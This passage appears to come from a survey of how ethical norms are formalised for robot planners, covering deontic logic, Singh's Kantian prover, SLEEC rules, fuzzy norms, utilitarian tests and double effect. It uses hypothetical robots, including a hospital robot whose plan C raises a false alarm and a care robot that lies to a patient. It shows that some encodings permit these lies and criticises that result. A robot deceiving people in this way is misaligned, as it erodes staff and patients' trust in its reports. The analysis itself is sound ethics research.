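| Weakly compliant | eventually(¬order ∧ collect) ∧ always((¬order ∧ collect) → eventually(destroy)) ∧ always(¬order → ¬medical) |
| Violating | eventually(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (collect ∧ ¬eventually(destroy)))) |

The organisation in Governatori's example now falls into the third group, as the lawyers thought it should.

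Governatori had anticipated this kind of answer. He accepts that someone could work out which courses of events are legal and write formulas to match, but objects that a human would then have done all the legal reasoning. Sorting courses of events into legal and illegal is enough for planning, so Alechina and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. But their formulas leave out the permission that the third section of the act refers to, and refer directly to the court order instead. If legislators later allowed organisations to collect personal information with the person's consent, the modeller would have to find and change every formula that depends on the permission.

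### Duties that arise only after a breach

The duty to destroy illegally collected data applies only to someone who has already broken a norm. Philosophers call such duties contrary-to-duty obligations. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm found that they cause trouble in deontic logic. His example has four sentences, here with their most literal symbols:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. O(go)
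2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. O(go → tell)
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. ¬go → O(¬tell)
4. He doesn't go. ¬go

The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others, but their formulas contradict each other. The first two give O(tell) by axiom K, and the last two give O(¬tell) by ordinary logic. By axiom D, these cannot both be true.

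Rewriting the formulas doesn't help. If the second sentence becomes go → O(tell), the contradiction disappears, but it then follows from the fourth, because an if-then statement with a false condition is automatically true. If the third becomes O(¬go → ¬tell), it follows from the first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* calls the two steps that produce the conflict "detachment", which means deriving an unconditional obligation from a conditional one. Deontic detachment starts from what ought to be the case, and factual detachment starts from what is the case. Standard Deontic Logic allows both. Even without axiom D, it implies that Jones ought to help his neighbours and also not tell them he is coming. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives a version that results in a duty to keep a promise and apologise for breaking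 it.

Many logicians replace O with a two-place operator, O(q/p), for "q ought to be the case, given p". In one interpretation, O(q/p) is true if q holds in the best of the worlds where p is true. New information can then cancel an obligation. In McNamara and Prakken's example, you should let someone use your salt shaker if they ask, but not if they ask and you know that it contains poison. The operator doesn't resolve Chisholm's paradox by itself, because the contradiction still follows if both kinds of detachment are valid. The best-worlds interpretation avoids the contradiction by giving up factual detachment.

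Another proposal makes detachment depend on time. The ideal duty applies until its breach can no longer be repaired, and the duty that follows from the breach applies after that. Chisholm's case doesn't fit, because Jones can decide not to go while he still has time both to go and to tell his neighbours. José Carmo and Andrew Jones therefore also treat the agent's decisions as fixed, and they separate ideal from actual obligations. In the promise example, you ideally ought to keep the promise and not apologise, but given your decision to break it, you actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. The second objection is weaker for a robot, because it plans from its current state, where past breaches are already fixed, so the actual obligations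 are the ones it can act on. Thomason and a co-author argue that the paradox has no single solution because it combines several separate problems, including how to formalise conditional obligations and how unconditional ones depend on context.

A planner that tests complete plans avoids some of these problems because it never needs to derive an unconditional obligation. Suppose a norm requires the hospital robot to enter quietly if it enters a room without consent. In Standard Deontic Logic, a robot that enters ought to enter quietly. Entering quietly implies entering, so the robot also ought to enter, which contradicts the ban on entering without consent. If the planner instead tests each plan against always(enter → quiet), every plan in which the robot never enters passes, and no duty to enter follows.

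The designer still has to decide how strict the first duty is. Suppose the robot must deliver on time and must alert a nurse if it is late. If the first duty is a hard constraint, it rules out every late plan, and the second duty has no effect. To make the alert matter, the designer could add an intermediate group like that of Alechina and colleagues, in which late plans with an alert count as weakly compliant, rank the duties, or attach a penalty to each breach.

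### Deriving a prohibition from Kant

In all these encodings, the designer supplies the norms. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) built a system that derives norms from Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Singh added the formula as an axiom to Carmo and Jones's logic, using about 100 lines of code in Isabelle, a program that constructs and checks proofs.

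The system judges maxims, the principles on which people understand themselves to be acting. A maxim has three parts: circumstances, an act and a goal. One example is "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money". The test rests on four definitions:

1. A person wills a maxim if they perform the act whenever the circumstances hold.
2. A maxim is effective for a person if the goal comes about exactly when that person wills the maxim.
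3. A maxim is not universalisable if it would cease to be effective once everyone willed it.
4. A maxim is well formed if the circumstances do not already include the act or the goal.

Any well-formed maxim that is not universalisable is prohibited. Singh discovered while building the system that the fourth definition was needed, because without it, maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast" made the logic inconsistent.

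This version of the test follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who thinks universalising a wrongful maxim defeats its purpose. An older reading prohibits only maxims that become impossible to follow when everyone adopts them. It rules out false promises, since nobody would accept promises any more, but not killing, which remains possible however many people do it. Korsgaard's example is a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. If all mothers did so, her own mother might have killed her as an infant, so the maxim undermines the security that its goal depends on.

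To prove that lying is prohibited, Singh defines a lie as a knowing falsehood whose goal requires someone to believe it, and assumes that if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody believes it. If everyone wills the maxim, nobody believes the lie and its goal fails, so the maxim is not universalisable and the axiom prohibits it. Plan C would fail in the same way, because if every robot facing an obstruction raised a false alarm, people would stop responding to alarms and the corridor would stay blocked. The system could therefore give a reason for the act value of −1 that the designer simply assigned to lying.

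It would probably not prohibit plan B. If every delivery robot crossed patients' rooms without consent, the medicine would still arrive, so the maxim would remain effective. Prohibiting the plan would require further assumptions about how patients would respond, or a different part of Kant's ethics.

Singh also proved that jokes are permissible, because the goal of a joke does not require anyone to believe it. Another proof shows that it is permissible to lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim. Korsgaard argues that this lie is permissible because the murderer is also lying, by concealing his purpose. Singh formalised assumptions about what the murderer would believe, but according to a comment beside the proof, they are too weak to produce a prohibition and the proof does not use them. The system therefore reaches Korsgaard's conclusion without using much of her reasoning.

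Singh tested the system for eight properties that a Kantian theory should have. For example, obligations should never contradict each other, and the theory should be able to prohibit natural acts like killing. The logic without the new axiom passed none of the tests, Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation passed two, and Singh's passed all eight. Since Singh chose the tests and used them during development, the score shows that the system behaves as intended but is weaker evidence that the interpretation of Kant is right.

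The verdicts depend heavily on the maxim's wording. "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get easy money" passes, because few people are called John Doe. Singh acknowledges this limitation and suggests that future work find ways to identify which circumstances are morally relevant. The system also lacks a component that turns a real situation into a maxim, which is likely to be the hardest part for a robot.

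### From principles to rules with exceptions

A more practical method starts from principles that people in a field already accept. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, call the results SLEEC rules, for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. They work with the people affected and with specialists such as lawyers and ethicists, in five stages:

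1. Identify general principles, such as dignity and autonomy.
2. Match the principles to what the robot can do, and write preliminary rules.
3. Look for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns that the rules raise.
4. Identify conflicts and resolve them where possible.
5. Refine the rules by adding exceptions.

In adult care, dignity can mean addressing a resident by the right title, keeping personal information confidential, letting residents make their own tea, leaving doors open so that they can move around, or helping them put on religious clothing. Townsend and colleagues stress that the process takes judgement and may lead people to revise their initial principles. They expect some moral conflicts to remain.

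Under one SLEEC rule, a nursing-home robot should open the curtains when a user asks. If the user is undressed, it should keep them closed and explain why. If the user is also highly distressed, it should open them even though the user is undressed. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), SLEEC rules determine how a system responds to particular conditions rather than its overall objectives, and the last exception that applies takes priority.

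To turn such rules into logic, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, first had to settle what "unless" means. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that she won't attend if she is in Rome. But a speaker could add that she may still join remotely, without any contradiction, so this is only a suggestion and not part of the meaning. "p unless q" therefore means only "if not q, then p". Adding "in which case r" supplies the missing half, "if q, then r". The curtain rule becomes three statements:

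asked ∧ dressed → ought to open

asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → ought to keep closed ∧ ought to explain

asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → ought to open

The robot's sensors supply the conditions, and a standard logic program derives the obligation from them. If the robot ought to open the curtains, the planner then looks for a plan in which they are eventually open.

Here each obligation is a plain variable, without the O operator and its axioms. This keeps the reasoning simple and avoids Chisholm's contradiction. But if two rules produced both "ought to open" and "ought to keep closed", the program would not detect the conflict unless the designer had added a statement that they exclude each other.

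The rule must also handle missing information. Suppose the user is not distressed but the sensors cannot detect whether she is dressed. In classical logic, neither obligation follows. Troquard and colleagues also wrote the rule in Answer Set Programming, where the program treats a user as undressed unless it has a record that she is dressed, so the curtains stay closed. That default is sensible for privacy, but the program also treats her as not distressed unless it has a record that she is, so a faulty sensor could hide an emergency.

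### Rules with vague conditions

"Highly distressed" has no sharp boundary, and "undressed" can be unclear too. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose handling such terms with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. They also replace "unless" with a chain of if, else-if and else, which they consider clearer for a machine.

For clothing, the user assigns a score to each kind of garment and sets a cut-off. In one example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a dress 1 and a nightgown 0.8, and the cut-off is 0.8. A top and trousers add up to 0.9, so the user counts as dressed. One sock (0.12) and a hat (0.11) add up to 0.23, which is below the cut-off. Only the highest score within a category counts, so extra socks make no difference.

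The robot estimates distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each measurement belongs to three levels to some degree. For example, a heart rate can be partly medium and partly high. With four inputs at three levels each, there are 81 combinations, and a rule assigns each one a low, medium or high level of distress, worth 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. A rule applies only as strongly as its weakest condition. If Dᵢ is the value that rule i assigns and wᵢ is its strength, the overall distress is the weighted average

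D* = Σ Dᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

In the worked example, D* is 0.635, which is above the 0.6 cut-off for "highly distressed", so the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed.

Assadi and Inverardi interpret scores above 0.6 as cases where high distress dominates. By their formula, however, a mixture of medium and high rules scores above 0.6 once the high rules have more than a third of the weight, and it scores 0.635 when the medium rules still have 55%. They also class a heart rate of 150 in a 40-year-old as medium, a rating that seems far too low for someone sitting in a chair. Such numbers determine whether privacy or distress takes priority, so they deserve as much scrutiny as the wording of the rule.

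Fuzzy logic makes the condition gradual but leaves the norm strict. The robot opens the curtains at 0.61 but not at 0.59. The advantage is that the boundary is explicit and users can set some of the numbers. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the method with this one case and have not tried it with users.

### Is a rule-following machine Kantian?

A Kantian might object that none of these machines follows Kant, because only the designer could act out of respect for the moral law. Singh's system comes closer to Kant by judging maxims instead of acts, but a person has to write the maxims. The robot has no understanding of its own conduct for the system to examine.

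Designers mostly concede this. Townsend and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can build a full ethical agent, and they design their rules for machines that fall short of one. Singh quotes Martin Mose Bentzen and Felix Lindner, who formalised another version of Kant's principle, as aiming "not to get close to a correct interpretation of Kant" but to contribute something useful to machine ethics.

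Kant distinguished between acting from duty and merely acting in accordance with it. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices only to keep his customers does what duty requires, but his honesty has no moral worth. Norms on plans can make a robot act in accordance with duty, and a patient who needs an honest robot may not care about the difference. Singh's claim to be faithful to Kant makes most sense as a claim about where a prohibition comes from. A designer could run the test on a maxim in advance and give the robot the resulting rule as an act value or a temporal formula, so that the robot does no Kantian reasoning itself.

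## How does a consequentialist norm rule out plans?

A consequentialist has less reason to mind that a robot can't act from duty, because on this view a plan is right or wrong according to what it brings about. Lindner and colleagues encode the most demanding version, the utilitarian principle. A plan with final state sₙ is permissible if and only if

u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′,

where u adds up the fact values in a state. The hospital robot's five plans end in states worth 4, 9, 10, 8 and 0, so only plan C, the false alarm, passes. The act value of −1 for lying makes no difference, because the sum contains only fact values. Plan E fails, which means that this norm includes a duty to act, something the test on act values could not express. In the trolley and footbridge problems, the utilitarian test likewise forbids doing nothing, and it permits pushing the man as readily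 as pulling the lever.

The comparison covers every reachable state, including those where the robot doesn't achieve its goal. Suppose a patient has collapsed nearby, and the robot can either fetch help, which leads to a final state worth 20, or deliver the medicine, but not both. Every plan that delivers the medicine is then impermissible. Searching all the reachable states takes far more computation than checking one plan for bad acts.

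### Early losses and later gains

The test applies to the total at the end of the plan because the total can fall early in a good plan. In plan D, it falls from 0 to −1 when the nurse leaves another patient waiting, then rises to 8 when the medicine arrives. A planner that rejected every action that lowers the total would rule out plan D. It would also rule out plan B, where the intrusion comes before the delivery, but would keep A, C and E.

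The designer still has to decide how far ahead to count a plan's consequences. Bench-Capon uses a scenario based on the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each agent works or plays. Playing is more pleasant, so it scores higher if the calculation stops at the next state. In winter, an agent that played has no food and dies unless a worker shares some. Sharing saves a life that winter, but Bench-Capon cites simulations in which norms collapsed when nobody punished violations, so a worker who always shares may face the same demand every year. For the hospital robot, a calculation that ends at the delivery includes no harm from the false alarm. One that ends a month later might have to include staff responding more slowly to alarms.

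### How the model changes the admissible set

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists eleven claims that classic utilitarians combined. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a designer can change one and keep the rest. The changes in this table affect which of the hospital robot's plans are admissible, but not what the robot can do.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | Admissible |
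|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values; highest total required | 4 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 0 | C |
| Original values; total of at least 8 required | 4 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 0 | B, C, D |
| No record of lateness, intrusion or waiting; highest total required | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | A, B, C, D |
| Only the patient who needs the medicine counts; highest total required | 4 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 | B, C |
| The other patient's wait counts triple; total of at least 8 required | 4 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 0 | B, C |

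The second row replaces maximising with satisficing, which accepts any outcome that is good enough. Turri writes in *Satisficing* that for maximising theories "only the best is good enough". Maximising would therefore make plan C impermissible if the robot were given a plan worth 11, whereas under a threshold plan C's status depends only on its own total.

Berreby and colleagues make a similar distinction between principles that compare actions and principles that assess each action independently. If helpfulness is the good, act utilitarianism permits only Gamma among their three experimental treatments. A principle that forbids only actions whose bad effects outweigh their good ones also permits Beta, whose net good is 5, but not Alpha, whose net good is −5. Another principle compares the treatments by their worst consequences and permits only Alpha, which kills the fewest patients.

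The third row leaves out the lasting facts that record what happened on the way, such as "privacy breached". Plans A to D all end with the patient having the medicine, the robot out of the room and the nurse back with the other patient, so without those facts they are equally good. Those facts account for all the differences between the four plans in the original model.

The last two rows concern whose welfare counts. Classic utilitarians include everyone affected and give equal benefits equal weight. Hooker (2020) explains in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that prioritarians give more weight to a benefit if the person who receives it is worse off. A prioritarian might give the other patient's wait three times the weight if that patient is very ill. Sufficientarians aim instead to bring everyone above an adequate level of welfare. Berreby and colleagues' framework allows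 for such adjustments by multiplying together the number of people affected, a weight for their group, and a weight for the value or right at stake.

All five rows use a single total, so a large enough gain can make up for any loss. Bench-Capon notes this problem in his scenario, where a community that counts only pleasure might prefer "a short and merry life to a long dull one". He therefore uses Maslow's hierarchy of needs to put food before play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter ranking, in which violations of rights always outweigh any other loss. Under this ranking, an agent may not violate a right to make people happier, but may still violate one right to prevent other violations.

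### A threshold for each value

Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, avoid a single total by giving each value its own threshold. Their formalisation has two main functions. The first is the agent's value profile, which gives each value v a weight t(v) for its importance to the agent. The second gives a weight w(v, p) to each proposition p, such as "medicine delivered on time", when the agent assesses it in terms of v. The acceptable propositions are those that fall short on no value:

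Acceptable = { p : there is no value v for which w(v, p) < t(v) }.

For example, an agent with a low threshold for taste accepts both good and bad coffee, while one with a high threshold accepts only good coffee. If a value has no bearing on a proposition, the weight is a question mark. Any comparison with a question mark is false, so the filter accepts the proposition on that value by default.

Wyner and colleagues apply this filter to STRIPS actions. An action may make only acceptable propositions true, and the propositions that a goal requires must be acceptable and compatible with one another. In their worked example, the thresholds are 1 for value Q and 2 for value P. Proposition p₁ scores 2 on Q but only 1 on P, so it is unacceptable, while p₂, p₃ and p₄ are acceptable. At the start p₁ and p₂ are true, and the agent's goal is p₄. Two plans achieve it:

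- The first plan makes p₃ true and p₁ false, then makes p₄ true.
- The second plan makes p₃ true and then p₄, and leaves p₁ true.

Both plans are permissible because neither brings about p₁. The filter excludes an action that makes both p₄ and p₁ true. Wyner and colleagues wrote a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, that finds the two plans. Adding the excluded action to the program's options produces no new plans.

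The paper also gives a stricter definition, under which an action that has an unacceptable proposition as a precondition must make that proposition false. It doesn't rule out the second plan, because neither of that plan's actions has p₁ as a precondition.

In the second plan p₁ is already true, so using the excluded action for the last step would lead to the same final state as the permitted one. The filter still excludes it because the test applies to what each action adds, not to the plan's final state. This makes the filter closer to a prohibition on acts than the word "consequentialist" suggests. Wyner and colleagues describe their approach as "act-based", meaning that they evaluate the consequences of single acts. Under this approach, a later gain can't justify an early loss. If "another patient kept waiting" falls below the hospital's threshold for care, plan D is inadmissible however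 much good the delivery does.

A hospital that sets a high threshold for privacy would rule out plan B, and prompt delivery could not compensate for the intrusion. Plan C would pass, because its only recorded effect is a prompt delivery. Adding the proposition "staff wrongly believe there is an emergency" would exclude plan C only if the hospital also had a value such as honesty and gave the proposition a low weight for that value.

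### Room for choice

Critics often call maximising consequentialism too demanding because it forbids everything but the best. Part of the worry is that people would have to give up too much of their own lives, which hardly applies to a robot because it has no life of its own. The practical problem is that maximising leaves little room for other norms. If the designer adds the prohibitions on lying and on entering without consent, maximising leaves no admissible plan, whereas a threshold of 8 leaves plan D.

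A weakness of satisficing is that the threshold is hard to justify. Raising it from 8 to 8.5 would rule out plan D. A threshold may also make no difference to what the robot does. If the robot picks the plan with the highest total from B, C and D, it raises the false alarm, as a maximiser would. Satisficing changes what the robot does only if another norm rules out plan C or the robot chooses by some other criterion, such as the time taken.

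A third option, scalar consequentialism, ranks acts as better or worse but has no moral requirements, so on its own it rules out no plan. Chappell argues in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* that the core insights of the maximising, satisficing and scalar views don't conflict. A planner can combine the satisficing and scalar views by using a threshold to define the admissible set of plans and a ranking to choose within it.

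### The permissible lie

Opponents of classical utilitarianism have long objected that it can't explain what is wrong with a lie that causes no pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the pluralist reply that false belief is bad in itself. The hospital's modeller could add the fact "staff deceived" to the final state of plan C. A value of −1 would bring plan C level with plan B, at 9. At any lower value, plan B would win, and the robot would breach privacy instead of lying. For the truthful plan D to win, both the deception and the breach of privacy would need values below −2. A modeller who adjusts the numbers until plan D wins has probably decided in advance that plan D is right, in which case the calculation adds little support.

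In *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) tested lies with higher stakes, using a simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. During the Spanish Civil War, Pablo's captors demand to know where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house, but Ramon is in the cemetery. The model assigns −4 to a killing and −3 to other harm. It assigns no value to deception itself, because Icard and colleagues consider its badness negligible when lives are at stake.

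They ran the utilitarian test once on Pablo's beliefs and once on the facts. On his beliefs, the best decision is to say that Ramon is in Madrid and escape while the captors check. On the facts, the Madrid lie is still permissible, but saying that Ramon is in the cemetery is not. Pablo would mean it as a lie, but it is true, so the captors would find Ramon and kill him. A planner can use only the first version, because it has only its own model of the world. Neither version involves probabilities, because each assumes a single description of the world.

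### Effects missing from the model

Bench-Capon compares a consequentialist agent to a chess program, which needs to evaluate positions and search through them. Chess programs do both very well, but the rules of chess fix every legal move and its result. Other settings are less predictable. Suppose the grasshopper has a gun that the designer did not foresee. An ant that relies on the designer's model refuses to share its food, and the grasshopper shoots it.

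The invented model of plan C has such gaps, since it omits the frightened patients and the staff who leave their work. If these effects were worth −3 in total, plan C would score 7 and fall below the threshold of 8. A maximising agent would then choose plan B. Rules can also fail in situations the designer didn't foresee. But Bench-Capon points out that an agent that obeyed the rules still acted rightly by deontological standards, whereas a consequentialist must call an act with bad unforeseen effects wrong, though perhaps excusable.

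### Calculating and following rules

Like Bentham, many consequentialists offer their principle as a criterion of rightness, not a decision procedure. Hooker argues that people should almost never decide by calculating. They often don't know all their options or what each would lead to, and finding out can take more effort than it is worth. Someone who walks to work for months while choosing between two cheap bicycles loses more than the difference in value between them. People also make mistakes and favour themselves. If everyone were known to lie, steal and break promises whenever their calculations favoured it, people would have little reason to trust one another. Hooker concludes that the decision procedure with the best results consists largely of familiar rules, including rules against lying and stealing, and reports that nearly all consequentialists agree.

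Some of these reasons are weaker for robots, which calculate quickly and need not favour themselves. But robots can be ignorant of the effects of their actions, and they depend on trust. If nurses knew that the robot would raise a false alarm whenever doing so gave a higher total, they would soon ignore its alarms. The designer could therefore use the utilitarian test in advance to choose a set of rules for the robot to follow. But if maximising remains the criterion of rightness, a robot that obeys a good rule against lying acts wrongly whenever a lie would have done more good.

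Rule consequentialism avoids this by making rules part of the criterion. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, describes a version in which the right rules are those that would have the best consequences if widely accepted. Berreby and colleagues encode a looser version, which adds up the totals of all the actions under a rule and forbids them if the sum is negative. They place the three experimental treatments under one rule, "uncertain cures", with a sum of −5 + 5 + 20 = 20. All three are therefore permissible, even Alpha, which does more harm than good. The program doesn't compare the rule with alternatives, such as one that allows only Beta and Gamma.

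The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* lists two objections to rule utilitarianism. The first is "rule worship", following a rule even when breaking it would do more good. The second is that the theory collapses into act utilitarianism, because if the designer adds an exception for every such case, the rule permits the same acts as act utilitarianism. Hooker's point about trust may answer both, since nurses could not rely on a robot whose rule was "never raise a false alarm unless it would do more good".

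Bench-Capon prefers a compromise from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who treated moral rules as useful shortcuts. An agent would normally follow the rules but reason from first principles in unfamiliar or critical situations, if it had time. This seems risky for a robot, because unfamiliar situations are where its model is most likely to omit an important effect.

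## How are norms about harm, means and intention encoded?

Act values and totals don't capture how an agent's conduct relates to a harm. People often blame someone more for causing a harm than for failing to prevent it, and even more if the person needed the harm to reach a goal or wanted it to happen. Lindner and colleagues encode these distinctions for plans, using little more than the goal, the effects of each action and the fact values.

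### Causing a harm

Under this definition, a plan causes a harm if skipping some of the agent's actions would prevent the harm. The planner checks this by replacing actions with the empty action and simulating the resulting plan. If a later action then lacks its preconditions, the simulation skips it too and continues, although an unmet precondition would normally make the whole sequence invalid. Timed events still happen on schedule.

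The hospital robot's plan B ends with a patient's privacy breached, which has a value of −1. The plan causes the breach because, if the robot did not enter the room, it would never cross it and the patient's privacy would stay intact.

The do-no-harm principle forbids causing harm in this sense. A plan π with final state sₙ is permissible if and only if, for every fact f that holds in sₙ and has u(f) < 0,

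f also holds in the final state of every π′ in Skip(π),

where Skip(π) contains every version of π in which the empty action replaces one or more of the original actions.

Comparing a plan only with doing nothing can miss a harm that the plan causes. Suppose that a wet floor counts as a harm, and a robot mops the floor dry and then spills water on it again. The floor would also be wet if the robot had skipped both actions, so the plan passes this test. But the floor would be dry if the robot had skipped only the spill, so the plan fails a test that also considers skipping some of the actions. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes the more usual account, which compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had not acted, or had followed some other default. With inaction as the default, the robot harms nobody. A rule for planners that Daniel Weld and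 Oren Etzioni proposed in 1994 also tolerates a harm at the end of a plan if the harm was there at the start.

Lindner and colleagues are more lenient in another respect. They let a robot cause a harm if it repairs the harm before the plan ends, which one of Weld and Etzioni's versions forbids. This complicates the search, because the planner can't discard a partial plan as soon as it causes a harm, since a later action might undo it. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, therefore adds a penalty to a partial plan for each harm that skipping actions would have avoided, and applies the full test only when a candidate plan reaches the goal.

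For the hospital robot, the do-no-harm principle permits plans A, C and E. Plan D fails because the other patient would not have had to wait if the robot hadn't asked the nurse for help. Plan C passes because its final state contains no harmful fact, and the test doesn't use the act value of lying. The principle thus permits a false alarm and forbids a truthful request, which is surely the wrong way round. Adding the fact "staff deceived", with a value of −1, would rule out plan C, since nobody is deceived if the robot skips the alarm, but plan D would still fail.

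Plan E passes however the modeller values a missed dose. An agent that does nothing has no actions to skip, so it causes nothing.

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov closed this gap in his first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. In Lindner and colleagues' encoding, a plan is impermissible if its final state contains a harm that some other plan would have avoided. Every plan that passes this test also passes do-no-harm. With the original values, the Asimovian principle permits the same three plans, because none of them ends with a harmful fact. If the modeller records a missed dose as a harm, plan E fails. If a 20-minute delay also counts as a harm, plan A fails too, which leaves only the false alarm. Plan A would still satisfy do-no-harm, because skipping its actions wouldn't bring the medicine any sooner.

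### Using a harm as a means

The no-instrumental-harm principle permits harm as a side effect of doing good but forbids harm that serves as a means to the goal. The planner tests for this by keeping the plan's actions but deleting the harmful fact from their effects. The harm counts as a means if the plan then no longer achieves the goal.

In plan D, the planner deletes "another patient kept waiting" from the effects of asking the nurse. The nurse still comes and the medicine still arrives, so the wait is a side effect. The privacy breach in plan B is also a side effect, because the plan requires the robot to cross the room but doesn't rely on the breach.

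When a fact is an effect of several actions, the planner has to try deleting it from every combination of them. Lindner and colleagues explain why with two examples. In one, an agent switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. Deleting "room illuminated" from just one action changes nothing, because the other still lights the room, so the planner has to delete it from both. In the other, each press of a switch toggles a light, and the plan includes two presses. Deleting both presses leaves the light as the plan would have left it, so the planner has to delete just one to find that a press matters.

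A plan can use harm as a means even if it doesn't cause that harm. Lindner and colleagues constructed an example in which a timed event brings about the harm whatever the agent does, so the agent doesn't cause it, but the goal fails if the agent's action produces its other effect without the harm.

### The five conditions of double effect

The principle of double effect, which has its roots in Catholic theology, combines a condition on means with conditions on acts, intentions and outcomes. Part of its appeal is that it matches ordinary judgement. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, cite experiments with trolley problems in which people's choices fitted the doctrine whatever their background or ethical persuasion. In Lindner and colleagues' version, a plan is permissible if it meets five conditions:

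1. Every action in the plan is good or neutral in itself.
2. At least one fact in the goal is good.
3. No fact in the goal is bad.
4. No harmful fact is a means to the goal.
5. The total value of the final state is above zero.

The goal represents the agent's intentions. The condition on the total is much weaker than the utilitarian test because it only requires the outcome to be good on balance, not the best available.

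The two trolley problems illustrate the conditions. In both, the goal is that the five people survive, and intervening leads to a total of 4. In the switch case, the trolley moves onto whichever track the lever selects and hits whoever is there. Pulling the lever is neutral in itself. If the bystander doesn't pull it, the man lives, so pulling it causes his death. But if the planner removes his death and keeps everything else the same, the five still survive, so his death is a side effect.

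In the footbridge case, the trolley kills the five if the man is still on the bridge when it advances. Pushing him is bad in itself, and its only effect is "man dead on track". If the planner deletes that effect, he stays on the bridge and the five die, so his death is a means to saving them. The push breaks two of the five conditions, the one on acts and the one on means, even though the total is above zero.

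| Principle | Pull the lever | Do nothing (switch) | Push the man | Do nothing (footbridge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Do-no-harm | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Asimovian | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
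| No instrumental harm | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |

Lindner and colleagues don't discuss how double effect applies to doing nothing. The table's verdict on doing nothing follows from their condition on the total, because five deaths bring it to −4. In the footbridge case, this leaves no permissible option, which few defenders of the doctrine would accept. Defenders use the doctrine to decide when someone may cause a harm, and a bystander who does nothing causes none. A designer should probably apply the five conditions only to plans in which the robot acts.

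For the hospital robot, double effect permits only plans A and D. The condition on acts rules out the intrusion in plan B and the lie in plan C. Plan E is ruled out because it never reaches the goal and its total of 0 is not above zero. Plan D is permitted because the other patient's wait is a side effect and the total is 8. Of the principles in the table, only double effect rules out the intrusion, the lie and inaction while permitting the truthful request.

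### Double effect in two other formalisms

An earlier encoding is used to evaluate single actions instead of plans. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents". Its models list the available actions, their possible consequences, a value for each, and the consequences the agent intends by each action. An equation for each consequence specifies when it occurs. One thing causes another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first (a "but-for" cause in law). The software checks this by assuming the first did not occur and recalculating the rest.

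Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a richer logic, with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends. They argue that a verifier can't infer an agent's intentions from its utility function. Winning a million dollars has high utility, but most people don't intend to win it, because they know it is out of reach. The verifier can't infer intentions from behaviour either. Suppose two self-driving cars must each hit a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine of double effect, although both did the same thing. A verifier therefore can't check compliance from a system's inputs and outputs alone. A planner is easier to check because it has an explicit goal.

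| | Lindner and colleagues, for plans | HERA | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the verdict | A whole plan | One action | One action, with its effects up to a time limit |
| Intentions | The facts in the goal | A list that the modeller supplies for each action | Statements that the logic derives, for example from obligations |
| Test for a means | Delete the harmful fact from the effects of some actions | Reverse the harmful consequence | Remove every statement that mentions a person or object involved in the harm |
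| Test cases | Switch and footbridge, worked through by hand | Switch, overloaded boat, lying robot | Switch and footbridge, with two people in danger instead of five |

HERA's lying case resembles the hospital robot's plan C. A care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't exercise. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthy, which has a value of 5. If the modeller gives the lie itself a value of −1, the condition on acts forbids the lie. If the modeller gives that value to Mr Smith's false belief instead, the condition on means forbids the lie, because the belief is his only reason for exercising. It is reassuring that the verdict is the same either way, since modellers could reasonably disagree about which of the two should carry the negative value. HERA permits pulling the lever and marks doing nothing as "not applicable", on the grounds that inaction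 has no direct consequences, although the paper's text also calls doing nothing permissible.

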